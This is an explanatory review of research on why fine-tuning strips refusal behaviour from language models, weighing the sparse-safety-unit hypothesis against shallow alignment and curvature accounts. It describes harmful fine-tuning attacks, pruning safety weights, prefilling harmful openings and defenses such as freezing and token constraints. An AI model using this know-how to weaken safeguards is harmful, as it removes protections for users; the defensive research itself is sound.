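# Sparse safety units as an explanation of why fine-tuning undoes safety alignment in language models

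## How fine-tuning undoes safety training, and the sparse-unit explanation

Safety alignment is the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task such as tutoring or writing code. Afterwards, the model will often answer requests it used to refuse, sometimes even when the new data contained nothing harmful. One of several proposed explanations is that refusal depends on a small set of weights, neurons or layers, so a modest amount of further training is enough to disturb it.

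### What training changes inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation passes through a series of layers, of which a moderately sized model has a few dozen. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of other numbers, called weights, and passes on the results. A neuron is one position in a layer. It combines many incoming numbers, each multiplied by its own weight, into one outgoing number. Researchers can also split a whole table of weights into a sum of much simpler tables, which they loosely call "ranks". Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that appears throughout this literature, has about seven billion weights.

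Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including instructions for fraud. Safety alignment then adjusts the same weights. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or collect ratings of its responses and train it to make the higher-rated ones more probable. After this training, a harmful request makes the opening tokens of a refusal far more probable than those of an answer. Refusal is learned in the same weights as the model's other behavior, not added as a separate filter, so later training can alter it too.

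Fine-tuning starts from the aligned weights, θ, and looks for a change to them, Δθ, that makes the answers in the new dataset as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises

−Σ log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ),

where the sum runs over all the request-and-answer pairs in the data. The weights move in small steps. Each step depends on a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets its size. No term in the formula stands for refusal, so a change that improves the answers and weakens refusal on the side costs nothing. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. A cheaper and very common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains small added tables, often with less than 1% as many numbers as the model itself.

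### Fine-tuning services and open weights

The available defenses depend on who runs the training. When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads data, and the company trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights. The company can screen the data, add examples of refusals, keep part of the model fixed during training, or test the model before giving the customer access. When the weights are open, users train the model themselves and can skip all of these precautions, so only a property of the released weights could preserve refusal.

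OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the best known of its kind. According to its *Deprecations* page, the service closed to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Managed fine-tuning of Google's and Anthropic's models was still available in 2026, according to the software vendor Tessl, and open-weight models are unaffected.

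### The 2023 finding

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and kept these requests separate from the harmful training data. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, using the policy, the request and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5, so it leaves out partial or hedged compliance.

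| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign), one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign), one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are widely used datasets of everyday instructions with answers. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team used both before and after training.

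The paper became famous for the imbalance of effort in the first row. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, and ten were enough to undo most of it in one of the two models. The damage also spread well beyond the training examples, to every kind of harmful request in the test, while the models kept their ordinary abilities. Qi and colleagues concluded that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model, a phrase that later researchers have tried to make precise in several ways.

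Fine-tuning on benign data did less damage to safety, and the amount depended on the training settings. In further runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage, perhaps because larger and less stable steps move the weights further from their aligned state. Extra passes over the data did not reliably increase the damage. In all the benign runs, models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suspected that this difference came from gaps in the original safety data or a bias left over from pretraining.

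### Whether newer models still lose refusal

Fine-tuning on harmful data can undo safety training. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 300 harmful examples each. Attack success rates, the share of harmful test requests that succeed, reached 97% to 98% on requests for malicious code. Far fewer examples can be enough. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised attack success above 70% on Gemma-2-2B. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights lost its refusals in the same way, so moderate scale does not prevent the problem.

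Results with benign data vary much more. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmfulness after one pass over Dolly, in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that benign fine-tuning also made the closed model GPT-4o-mini produce more toxic text when it did not refuse. But in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect from a cleaned version of Alpaca. After training on it, three recent Llama and Qwen models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on one standard benchmark, using a five-point harmfulness scale where 1 is a clear refusal. The same models scored between 4.59 and 4.74 after training on harmful data.

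Part of this disagreement comes from differences in how people train models. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe responses after benign fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing better training settings, with no loss of usefulness. The dataset also mattered. Alpaca and Dolly produced attack success rates of 18% and 16% on Llama-2, while ORCA, another instruction dataset, produced a rate of almost zero. The training method can matter even more. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, while with LoRA the rate was 2.4%. But LoRA doesn't always prevent the harm, since the pass over Dolly that harmed the Llama and Qwen models also used it.

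How safety is measured accounts for some of the rest. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen3 models with LoRA on benign tasks and tracked their harmfulness over five passes through the training data. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models finished near where they had started. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored poorly on safety at the start became safer. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. The direction of change could also depend on the benchmark, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one and less safe on another after training on school mathematics.

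So the finding about harmful data has held up well, while the damage from benign fine-tuning ranges from severe to none. These recent studies tested only open models of up to 32 billion weights and one small closed model, not the largest current models.

### The sparse-unit explanation

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that refusal is fragile because it occupies little of the model. They searched the Llama-2 chat models for parts that matter to refusal but not to general ability, and traced refusal to about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks. Weights, neurons, ranks or layers can be called safety units if removing them weakens refusal much more than it weakens accuracy on ordinary tasks (utility).

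Wei and colleagues put the link to fine-tuning cautiously. Sparsity, they wrote, "may help explain" why fine-tuning compromises safety so easily, and the vulnerability "may stem from" the sparse distribution of these regions. Others have since repeated the idea with fewer qualifications. Spelled out as an argument, it has four premises, the last of which is also its practical payoff:

1. Refusal depends on few units.
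2. Fine-tuning changes those units.
3. That change is what removes refusal.
4. Protecting those units, or spreading safety over more of them, would therefore preserve refusal.

Each of these needs its own evidence, but support for one is easily mistaken for support for the others. If refusal collapses when researchers remove certain units, that is evidence for the first premise, because it shows that refusal in the aligned model depends on those units. It doesn't show what happens when someone fine-tunes the model. "Few" is also relative, since 3% of seven billion weights is still about 200 million. An earlier paper, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), found that three methods of safety training change the weights only minimally. This doesn't establish that the change is confined to a few weights, because a slight change could be spread across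 many.

The second premise is nearly trivial if it means only that the safety units change, because full fine-tuning changes almost every weight slightly. To explain anything, it has to mean that the safety units change enough, or in such a direction, that refusal weakens. The third premise is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. The obvious one is to freeze the safety units, so that they can't change, and check whether the model still refuses after the same training.

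Even then, the fourth does not necessarily follow, because training with the safety units frozen might still produce compliance by rerouting through other parts of the model. Wei and colleagues found that freezing helped only against minor changes to the model, and suggested that fine-tuning may create "new pathways" around the original mechanism. Spreading safety across more units instead assumes that fine-tuning cannot disable many units as readily as a few. Freezing also requires control of the training, which a provider has but a publisher of open weights gives up. Wider spreading would be built into the weights before release, so it might help in both settings.

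It also matters whether the safety units carry the ability to recognise harmful requests or the ability to refuse them. Tian and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on their models' internal states could still separate harmful from benign requests almost perfectly after the harmful fine-tuning, even though the models then complied with nearly all the harmful ones. This shows that the information was still there, but it does not prove that the original mechanism was intact, because they trained new classifiers for the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning probably breaks something between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and an account of safety units should identify where that happens.

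*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists three rivals to the sparse-unit explanation: that safety training affects only the first few output tokens, that models are "elastic" and revert towards their pretraining, and that the damage depends on how the fine-tuning data relate to the original safety data. The first, called shallow alignment, is the closest rival. It and the sparse-unit explanation could both be true, because shallow alignment concerns which part of the response safety training affects, while the sparse-unit explanation concerns where refusal is located in the model.

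### Why harmful and benign data may need different explanations

An aligned model gives the answers in a harmful dataset a low probability because it tends to refuse such requests, and fine-tuning on those answers reverses this tendency. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the requests in a harmful training set before fine-tuning and 1% afterwards. In a benign set drawn from Alpaca, it refused 2% before and 1% after, so there was little refusal to remove. This explains why training on harmful data reduces refusal, but not why ten examples are enough or why the effect extends so far beyond them. Sparse safety units would offer an answer, since only a small part of the model would have to change. But training pushes the model towards compliance for as long as it continues, and if the safety units cannot change, that pressure acts on the rest of the model.

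When the fine-tuning data is benign, the loss of refusal is a side effect, so it needs more explanation than when the data is harmful. Qi and colleagues guessed that either the model forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness works against harmlessness. *DataShield* (2026) develops a version of the second guess, the hypothesis that benign fine-tuning mainly makes a model more compliant in general. Sparse safety units would help explain why refusal suffers more than other abilities, since there would be fewer other units to compensate when these change. They would also fit the sensitivity to training settings, if gentler training changes these few units only slightly. Freezing them should work better here than against harmful data, because ordinary task data doesn't reward compliance with harmful requests.

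Wang and colleagues reject the division between harmful and benign damage. They argue that both come from the same shift from refusing to complying, which the model learns on different inputs and then carries over to harmful requests. They showed that data without harmful content can raise harmfulness to between 2.1 and 2.8 on their scale if the training works against the model's initial refusals. That is far more than ordinary Alpaca data did, but well below the effect of harmful data. If they are right, showing that refusal survives training on ordinary task data gives little assurance that it will survive training on data that push against refusal, whatever their content.

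## Experiments that remove or freeze safety units

Removal experiments test the first premise of the sparse-unit explanation, and freezing experiments test the third. Both require researchers to rank the units beforehand, and teams do this in different ways.

### How researchers find safety units

Wei and colleagues used two sets of examples: harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary instructions with answers. For each weight W they computed

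importance = |W × ∂L/∂W|,

averaged over the examples in a set. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the example's response a low probability. The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if W became zero. They took the few percent of weights that mattered most to refusals, then discarded any that also ranked near the top for ordinary answers. Without this second step, removing the top-ranked weights cut accuracy on ordinary tasks from 58% to about 35%. Many of the weights that matter most to refusal are therefore also weights that the model needs for everything else.

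Wei and colleagues call these single weights "neurons", so their percentages are easy to misread. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, scored whole neurons and channels, each involving thousands of weights. A neuron scores higher if its output varies a lot across the examples and if later weights amplify that output. They compared each unit's score on refusals with its score on ordinary answers and sorted the units into four groups. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of units mattered only to safety, 13.3% only to utility, 70.6% to both and 14.9% to neither.

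Li and Kim hypothesize that safety alignment teaches a model little more than whether to fulfill or refuse a request, along with some standard ways of refusing. The model already has the knowledge needed to comply. They infer that a few units should be enough to carry such a simple decision. This doesn't strictly follow, since a network can spread even a simple decision over many units, but removal experiments can test it.

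### Removing safety units

Models stop refusing most harmful requests when researchers set the safety units to zero. In the table below, the results for weights and ranks come from Wei and colleagues, and those for neurons and channels come from Li and Kim. Both teams counted an attack as successful if the response lacked the usual refusal phrases, so the figures measure loss of refusal, not how harmful the answers were. Accuracy is the average over six tests of reasoning and language understanding.

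| Model | Units removed | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4% of weights | near 0% → 92% | 58% → 51% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6 of 4,096 ranks | near 0% → 71% | 58% → 58% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.3% of neurons and channels | 10% → 66% | 58.3% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% of neurons and channels | 15.5% → 86.5% | 61.2% → 57.6% |
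| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2% of neurons and channels | 14.5% → 62.5% | 66.2% → 63.3% |

The 66% in the third row may be unreliable. Li and Kim tested the model with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Attack success rose from 3% to 19% with the prompt and from 18% to 84% without it. The paper gives 66% as the average of 19% and 84%, but the average is about 52%.

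The drop in accuracy in the first row, from 58% to 51%, is also larger than it looks, because random guessing would score about 38% on these six tests. The model lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. Removing ranks did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it left more refusals in place.

Still, the safety units seem special. When Li and Kim removed 6.8% of Llama-3's units, all of which mattered only to utility, accuracy fell by 17 points while attack success rose only from 15.5% to 20%. Removing a similar number of units that mattered to neither safety nor utility had little effect on attack success or accuracy. Other teams have found small sets of safety neurons by different methods. According to Li and Kim's review, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched neurons off one group at a time and found that fewer than 1% were critical to safety, mostly in early layers. Chen,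 Wang and colleagues (2024) restored most of a model's safety by overwriting the outputs of about 5% of its neurons.

These results support a limited form of the sparse-unit explanation's first premise: refusal in these models depends on a small set of units. But those units may not be enough to produce refusal by themselves. Li and Kim describe safety as "relying on (not constructed by)" them, since refusal also needs knowledge from the mixed-purpose units. Removal is also a poor guide to fine-tuning, which usually makes much smaller changes than setting a weight to zero and changes other weights at the same time.

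Li and Kim tried to close this gap by scoring the units of Llama-2-7B-Chat again after fine-tuning it on Dolly. About two thirds of the safety units had become mixed-purpose. They concluded that fine-tuning gains utility by taking over units that had served safety. Their figures only partly support this. No safety units became utility-only, and units moved between the mixed-purpose and utility-only groups at almost equal rates in each direction (1.3% and 1.1% of all units). A change in a unit's score also can't show that the change weakened refusal.

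### Freezing safety units

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights that ranked highest for refusal. In one setting they froze 67% of all weights, far more than the 3% they had identified as safety units. Attack success after 10 examples was then 23%, compared with 53% when every weight could change. After 100 examples it was 89%, compared with 94%. Freezing about 10% of the weights made practically no difference for any number of examples.

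Li and Kim concluded the opposite, that freezing preserves safety. Their light setting froze the safety units and another 6% of units from the mixed-purpose group, and their heavy setting froze the safety units and the whole mixed-purpose group. The table shows the share of responses to harmful requests that GPT-4 gave the worst possible harmfulness score. GSM8K is a dataset of school mathematics problems.

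| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Light freezing | Heavy freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
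| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

In Llama-2, the heavy setting freezes about 72% of the units (1.3% plus 70.6%), which is too many to test whether a sparse set matters and is similar to the most that Wei and colleagues froze. The light setting freezes about 7%, which is much closer to such a test. It cut the harmful rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. However, Li and Kim trained for one pass under heavy freezing before switching to the light setting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of light freezing. For lack of computing power, they also froze the first 12 blocks of layers in Llama-3, which complicates those results.

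Neither team reports what happens when it freezes the same number of randomly chosen units. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from choosing the right units and how much from training less of the model. Li and Kim argue that it comes from the choice of units, because LoRA, which trains very few parameters, damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. But LoRA's added matrices can alter the effect of any weight they are attached to, so LoRA is a poor substitute for random freezing. Li and Kim's appendix has a closer comparison, in which they froze 6.3% of the units using the ranking method of Zhao and colleagues. After the model was trained on Alpaca, a separate judge model, Llama Guard, flagged 12.4% of its responses, compared with 12.1% when Li and Kim's own units were frozen and 18.4% when nothing was frozen. On other measures, their own choice of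 units did clearly better.

The number of training examples is a poor guide to how severe the training was, which weakens Li and Kim's claim that their method is a large advance. They base the claim on their method withstanding all of Alpaca, while the earlier one failed after 50 examples. But with nothing frozen, Wei and colleagues' model reached 94% attack success after 100 Alpaca examples, while Li and Kim's reached only 5.3% after all 52,000. The tests were nearly the same and both used refusal phrases to judge success, so the gap probably comes from the training settings. Li and Kim did make their test harder in one way, by doubling the number of passes for the frozen models. These models fit the new data at least as well as the unfrozen ones, so they didn't stay safe simply by learning less.

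The two sets of results suggest that freezing helps most when fine-tuning would have done only moderate damage. In Llama-2, heavy freezing prevented about 73% of the rise in harmful responses after training on Alpaca. In Mistral, which was less safe to begin with and lost far more of its refusals, it prevented about 31% after Alpaca and 8% after GSM8K. The 100-example runs of Wei and colleagues resemble the Mistral results. Llama-3 fits this pattern less well, because Alpaca did only moderate damage but heavy freezing prevented only about a fifth of it.

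None of these experiments used harmful training data. Li and Kim call their runs "fine-tuning attacks", but every dataset they used was benign. In their appendices, they also tested the models with adversarial prompts after benign fine-tuning. These experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if a customer uploaded harmful training examples.

### Rerouting or missed units

Wei and colleagues attributed the failure of the freezing experiment to rerouting, an idea they took from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). That paper studied how training on preferences makes GPT-2 medium, a small, early model, less toxic. Lee and colleagues first found neurons whose outputs made toxic words more probable. They then trained the model to prefer non-toxic continuations, which cut its average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21. The toxic neurons'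 weights hardly changed, but small changes spread across the layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those neurons less. The model was still capable of toxic output, and Lee and colleagues could easily bring it back.

Lee and colleagues' result shows that training can bypass a mechanism without dismantling it. In their case, safety training bypassed toxic neurons, whereas Wei and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning bypasses safety units. Lee and colleagues also had more direct evidence, because they measured the fall in the toxic neurons' activity. Wei and colleagues observed only that the model complied although many of its weights were frozen, and they did not trace a new pathway.

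Another possible explanation is that the scoring missed some of the weights that matter. The formula multiplies the derivative by the weight's current value, so a weight close to zero gets a low score even if a small change to it would strongly affect refusal. Fine-tuning could still change such a weight while others were frozen. The score is suited to predicting the effect of removing a weight, which sets it to zero, but fine-tuning usually moves weights to other values.

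Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, used a score that avoids this problem:

importance = |ΔW × ∂L/∂W|,

where ΔW is the amount by which fine-tuning actually changed the weight. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on 100 harmful examples, ranked the weights, and copied the new values of the top 20% into the original aligned model. The result was about as harmful as the fully fine-tuned model. When they ranked the weights by Wei and colleagues' formula instead, they had to copy more of them to get the same effect. Their own score had a built-in advantage, since it uses the changes that fine-tuning made. Even so, the result suggests that the weights whose removal would hurt refusal most are not quite the same as those through which fine-tuning weakens it. And 20% of the weights is a much larger share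 than 3%.

Poppi and colleagues then froze the weights they had located and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. Safety still failed, and they found changes outside the frozen set that were enough to make the model comply. Identifying these changes makes this stronger evidence for rerouting than the earlier freezing test. The weights involved may form a new route around the refusal mechanism, or they may have been part of that mechanism all along. If the route is new, the original refusal signal should survive the fine-tuning, which researchers can check by measuring the model's internal states.

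### Removing directions instead of units

Safety might also lie in a pattern of changes spread across many weights, which ranking single units would not reveal. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of weight settings, and a set of directions spans a linear subspace. Some defenses are based on the assumption that safety has its own subspace, which they try to protect by filtering the weight changes from fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

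They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and split the difference into directions, ordered by size. The k largest were the candidate safety directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. From the resulting change Δ they removed everything that lay along the candidate directions:

Δ′ = (I − UUᵀ)Δ,

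where the columns of U are the k directions and I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ as it is. If these directions carried safety in particular, removing them should have made the model much less harmful at little cost to its mathematics. Instead, harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, and accuracy in mathematics fell faster.

In a related experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues did the opposite and kept only the part of a change that lay along the candidate directions. This preserved more of the training's effect than keeping a random part did, for both useful and harmful data. They concluded that the directions strongly affect learning in general and are not specific to safety. The results for Llama-2-7B fit this conclusion less well. When they kept half of the directions after harmful training, the model's harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 2.61 on a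 five-point scale, compared with about 2.1 for random directions. After training on mathematics, the choice of directions hardly affected accuracy, which was 26% and 25%.

The results count against defenses that filter fine-tuning along the main directions of alignment, since this filtering also removes much of the useful learning. The results don't directly refute the existence of a sparse set of safety neurons. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment had changed the weights, and a few small changes could matter a great deal to refusal without appearing among the largest directions. They didn't test individually chosen neurons, and they accept that sets of neurons or layers may mediate safety behavior.

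Their findings are also compatible with the result that removing six ranks from Llama-2-7B-Chat weakened refusal without reducing accuracy. Wei and colleagues chose those ranks for their effect on the aligned model's refusals and excluded directions that mattered to ordinary answers. Refusal in a finished model could well depend on a few such directions, while fine-tuning can undermine it along many others.

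## Measurements and theory of what fine-tuning changes

Researchers use removal and freezing experiments to look for refusal in a model's weights. Some have also measured how fine-tuning changes the model's output, token by token. Others have asked why training on ordinary data should disturb refusal if refusal depends on so little of the model.

### Safety alignment a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the base models, which have had no safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

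D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If the aligned model gives a refusal 99% and an answer 1%, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%, it is about 2.2. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A little way into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

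Safety training can stop this early because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(rest given first token).

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, but the model would still complete the answer if something else supplied the first token. Ordinary safety training seldom changes the second factor. Example refusals don't start with harmful text, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize.

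A refusal opening by itself can also greatly reduce harmful responses. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama-2 base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2%. Conversely, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the aligned model responded harmfully 42% of the time.

Harmful fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the early tokens of a response. The aligned model gave the openings of harmful answers very low probabilities, so these tokens had the highest loss and produced the largest gradients. Attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

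### Protecting the first tokens and training for recovery

To test whether the early tokens were responsible, the same team limited how far their probabilities could move. They multiplied each token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β),

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the aligned model. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. With β = 2, a tenfold rise in probability cuts w to about 0.02, while with β = 0.1 it cuts w only to about 0.88. The team used larger values of β for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

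The early-token constraint cut attack success after harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6% in Llama-2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% in Gemma. A weak constraint on every token left it at 86.2% in Llama-2. A strong constraint on every token cut it to 0.5%, but the model then reached only 2% accuracy when fine-tuned on school mathematics, compared with 37% under the early-token constraint and 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the opening was therefore enough in these tests, but they don't show that it is necessary, because none applied a strong constraint to later tokens alone. Like freezing, the method works only if the provider controls the training.

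The other remedy was to deepen the alignment before anyone fine-tuned the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Test | Attack success, original model | Attack success, recovery-trained model |
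|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries (benign) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries (benign) | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the damage from benign data, but harmful fine-tuning still succeeded more than half the time. This is unsurprising because training on harmful examples reinforces the whole harmful answer, which works against the deeper refusals too. Some of the gain may come from extra safety training in general, since half of the examples were plain refusals.

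### Few tokens and few units

Safety alignment can mainly affect the first few tokens of a response without depending on a small number of units. Every layer contributes to the first token, so safety training could change that token through tiny adjustments to billions of weights. Alignment could also depend on a handful of neurons that suppress harmful text throughout a response. It would both depend on few units and mainly affect the first few tokens if a small group of units acted mostly at the start, by making a refusal opening more probable.

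If a defense freezes the safety units, fine-tuning can still produce a compliant opening by changing other weights, whereas a constraint on the opening works against any combination of weight changes that would produce one. This may be why the token constraint held up when Llama-2 was fine-tuned on harmful data, while freezing failed in Poppi and colleagues' experiments with harmful data, although the two teams used different models and tests.

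Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring both properties in one model. They found that the probability of a refusal in Llama-3.1-8B was especially sensitive to a few directions of weight change. After benign fine-tuning, starting the response with the opening words of a refusal cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9%, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version with more safety training. They didn't test whether those few directions mainly affect the first tokens, which would connect the two accounts.

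Alignment does not have to be shallow. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model trained to assess a request before committing to a decision differed from its unaligned version throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. Ordinary aligned models also seem to detect harm deeper into a response than they act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, they can use the model's internal states to tell harmful responses from harmless ones more easily as the text gets longer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) takes a different approach to protecting output. It identifies particular "safety tokens" by comparing the probabilities from aligned and base models.

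### The random-update objection

The sparse-unit explanation has a theoretical problem. If refusal depends on a small part of the model, fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose should not affect that part.

Fine-tuning moves a model from one point to another in a space with one dimension for each weight. If refusal depends on 3% of the dimensions, a move in a random direction will have, on average, about 3% of its squared length in them. With billions of dimensions, almost every random move comes very close to that average. Sparsity alone is therefore no reason to expect benign training to damage refusal.

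Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, put this mathematically. For a small change Δθ, the damage to safety is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's safe responses change after a small step in each direction. For a random step of length η in n dimensions, the average damage is η²/(2n) times the sum of the sensitivities in all directions, so concentrating the same total sensitivity in fewer directions doesn't change the average damage.

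Random changes could still do harm, because the sum may be large. Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights and found that refusal disappeared at a noise level where usefulness was still declining slowly. Refusal was therefore more fragile than general ability, even without any training data. But noise added to every weight can amount to a much larger change than fine-tuning makes, so the experiment doesn't show that a random change the size of a typical fine-tuning update would be enough to remove refusal.

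Real fine-tuning updates aren't random, but they can overlap with safety-related directions no more than with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much of an update's squared length lay along the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. After both useful and harmful training, this share grew in proportion to the number of directions, just as it did for random directions. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for users' tasks and for safety opposed each other in a large fraction of training steps, which seems to conflict with this result. But the frequency of opposition is weak evidence without its size, because two random directions also oppose each other half the time, usually very slightly.

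### How curvature could steer training towards refusal

Springer and colleagues answer the objection by looking at how the direction of training changes. Their argument has three conditions:

1. Safety is highly sensitive to a small set of directions.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient, g, has almost no component in those directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards them.

For continuous training over a short time t, the change in the weights is

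Δθ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms,

where H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second may not.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let x be movement along a direction that improves the task, y movement along a direction to which safety is sensitive, and −x − cxy the fine-tuning loss. At the starting point, x = y = 0, the loss falls only along x, so training first moves in that direction. Once x has grown, the loss also falls along y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λy², where λ is the sensitivity, it is then about λc²t⁴/8.

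This fourth-power growth is the paper's main result. Doubling the training time makes y four times as large and the damage 16 times as large. In the general theorem, the fourth power is a lower bound, so the real damage could grow faster. If the initial gradient does point into the sensitive directions, as it may for harmful data, damage begins at once and grows with t².

The proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned by the chosen measure, that the loss is smooth, and that training follows the gradient continuously instead of in separate steps on small batches. The result holds only after the turning has had time to outweigh any small initial component in the sensitive directions, and before the terms left out of the formula start to matter. "Damage" here means a change in the probabilities of safe responses, and attack success may not change at the same rate.

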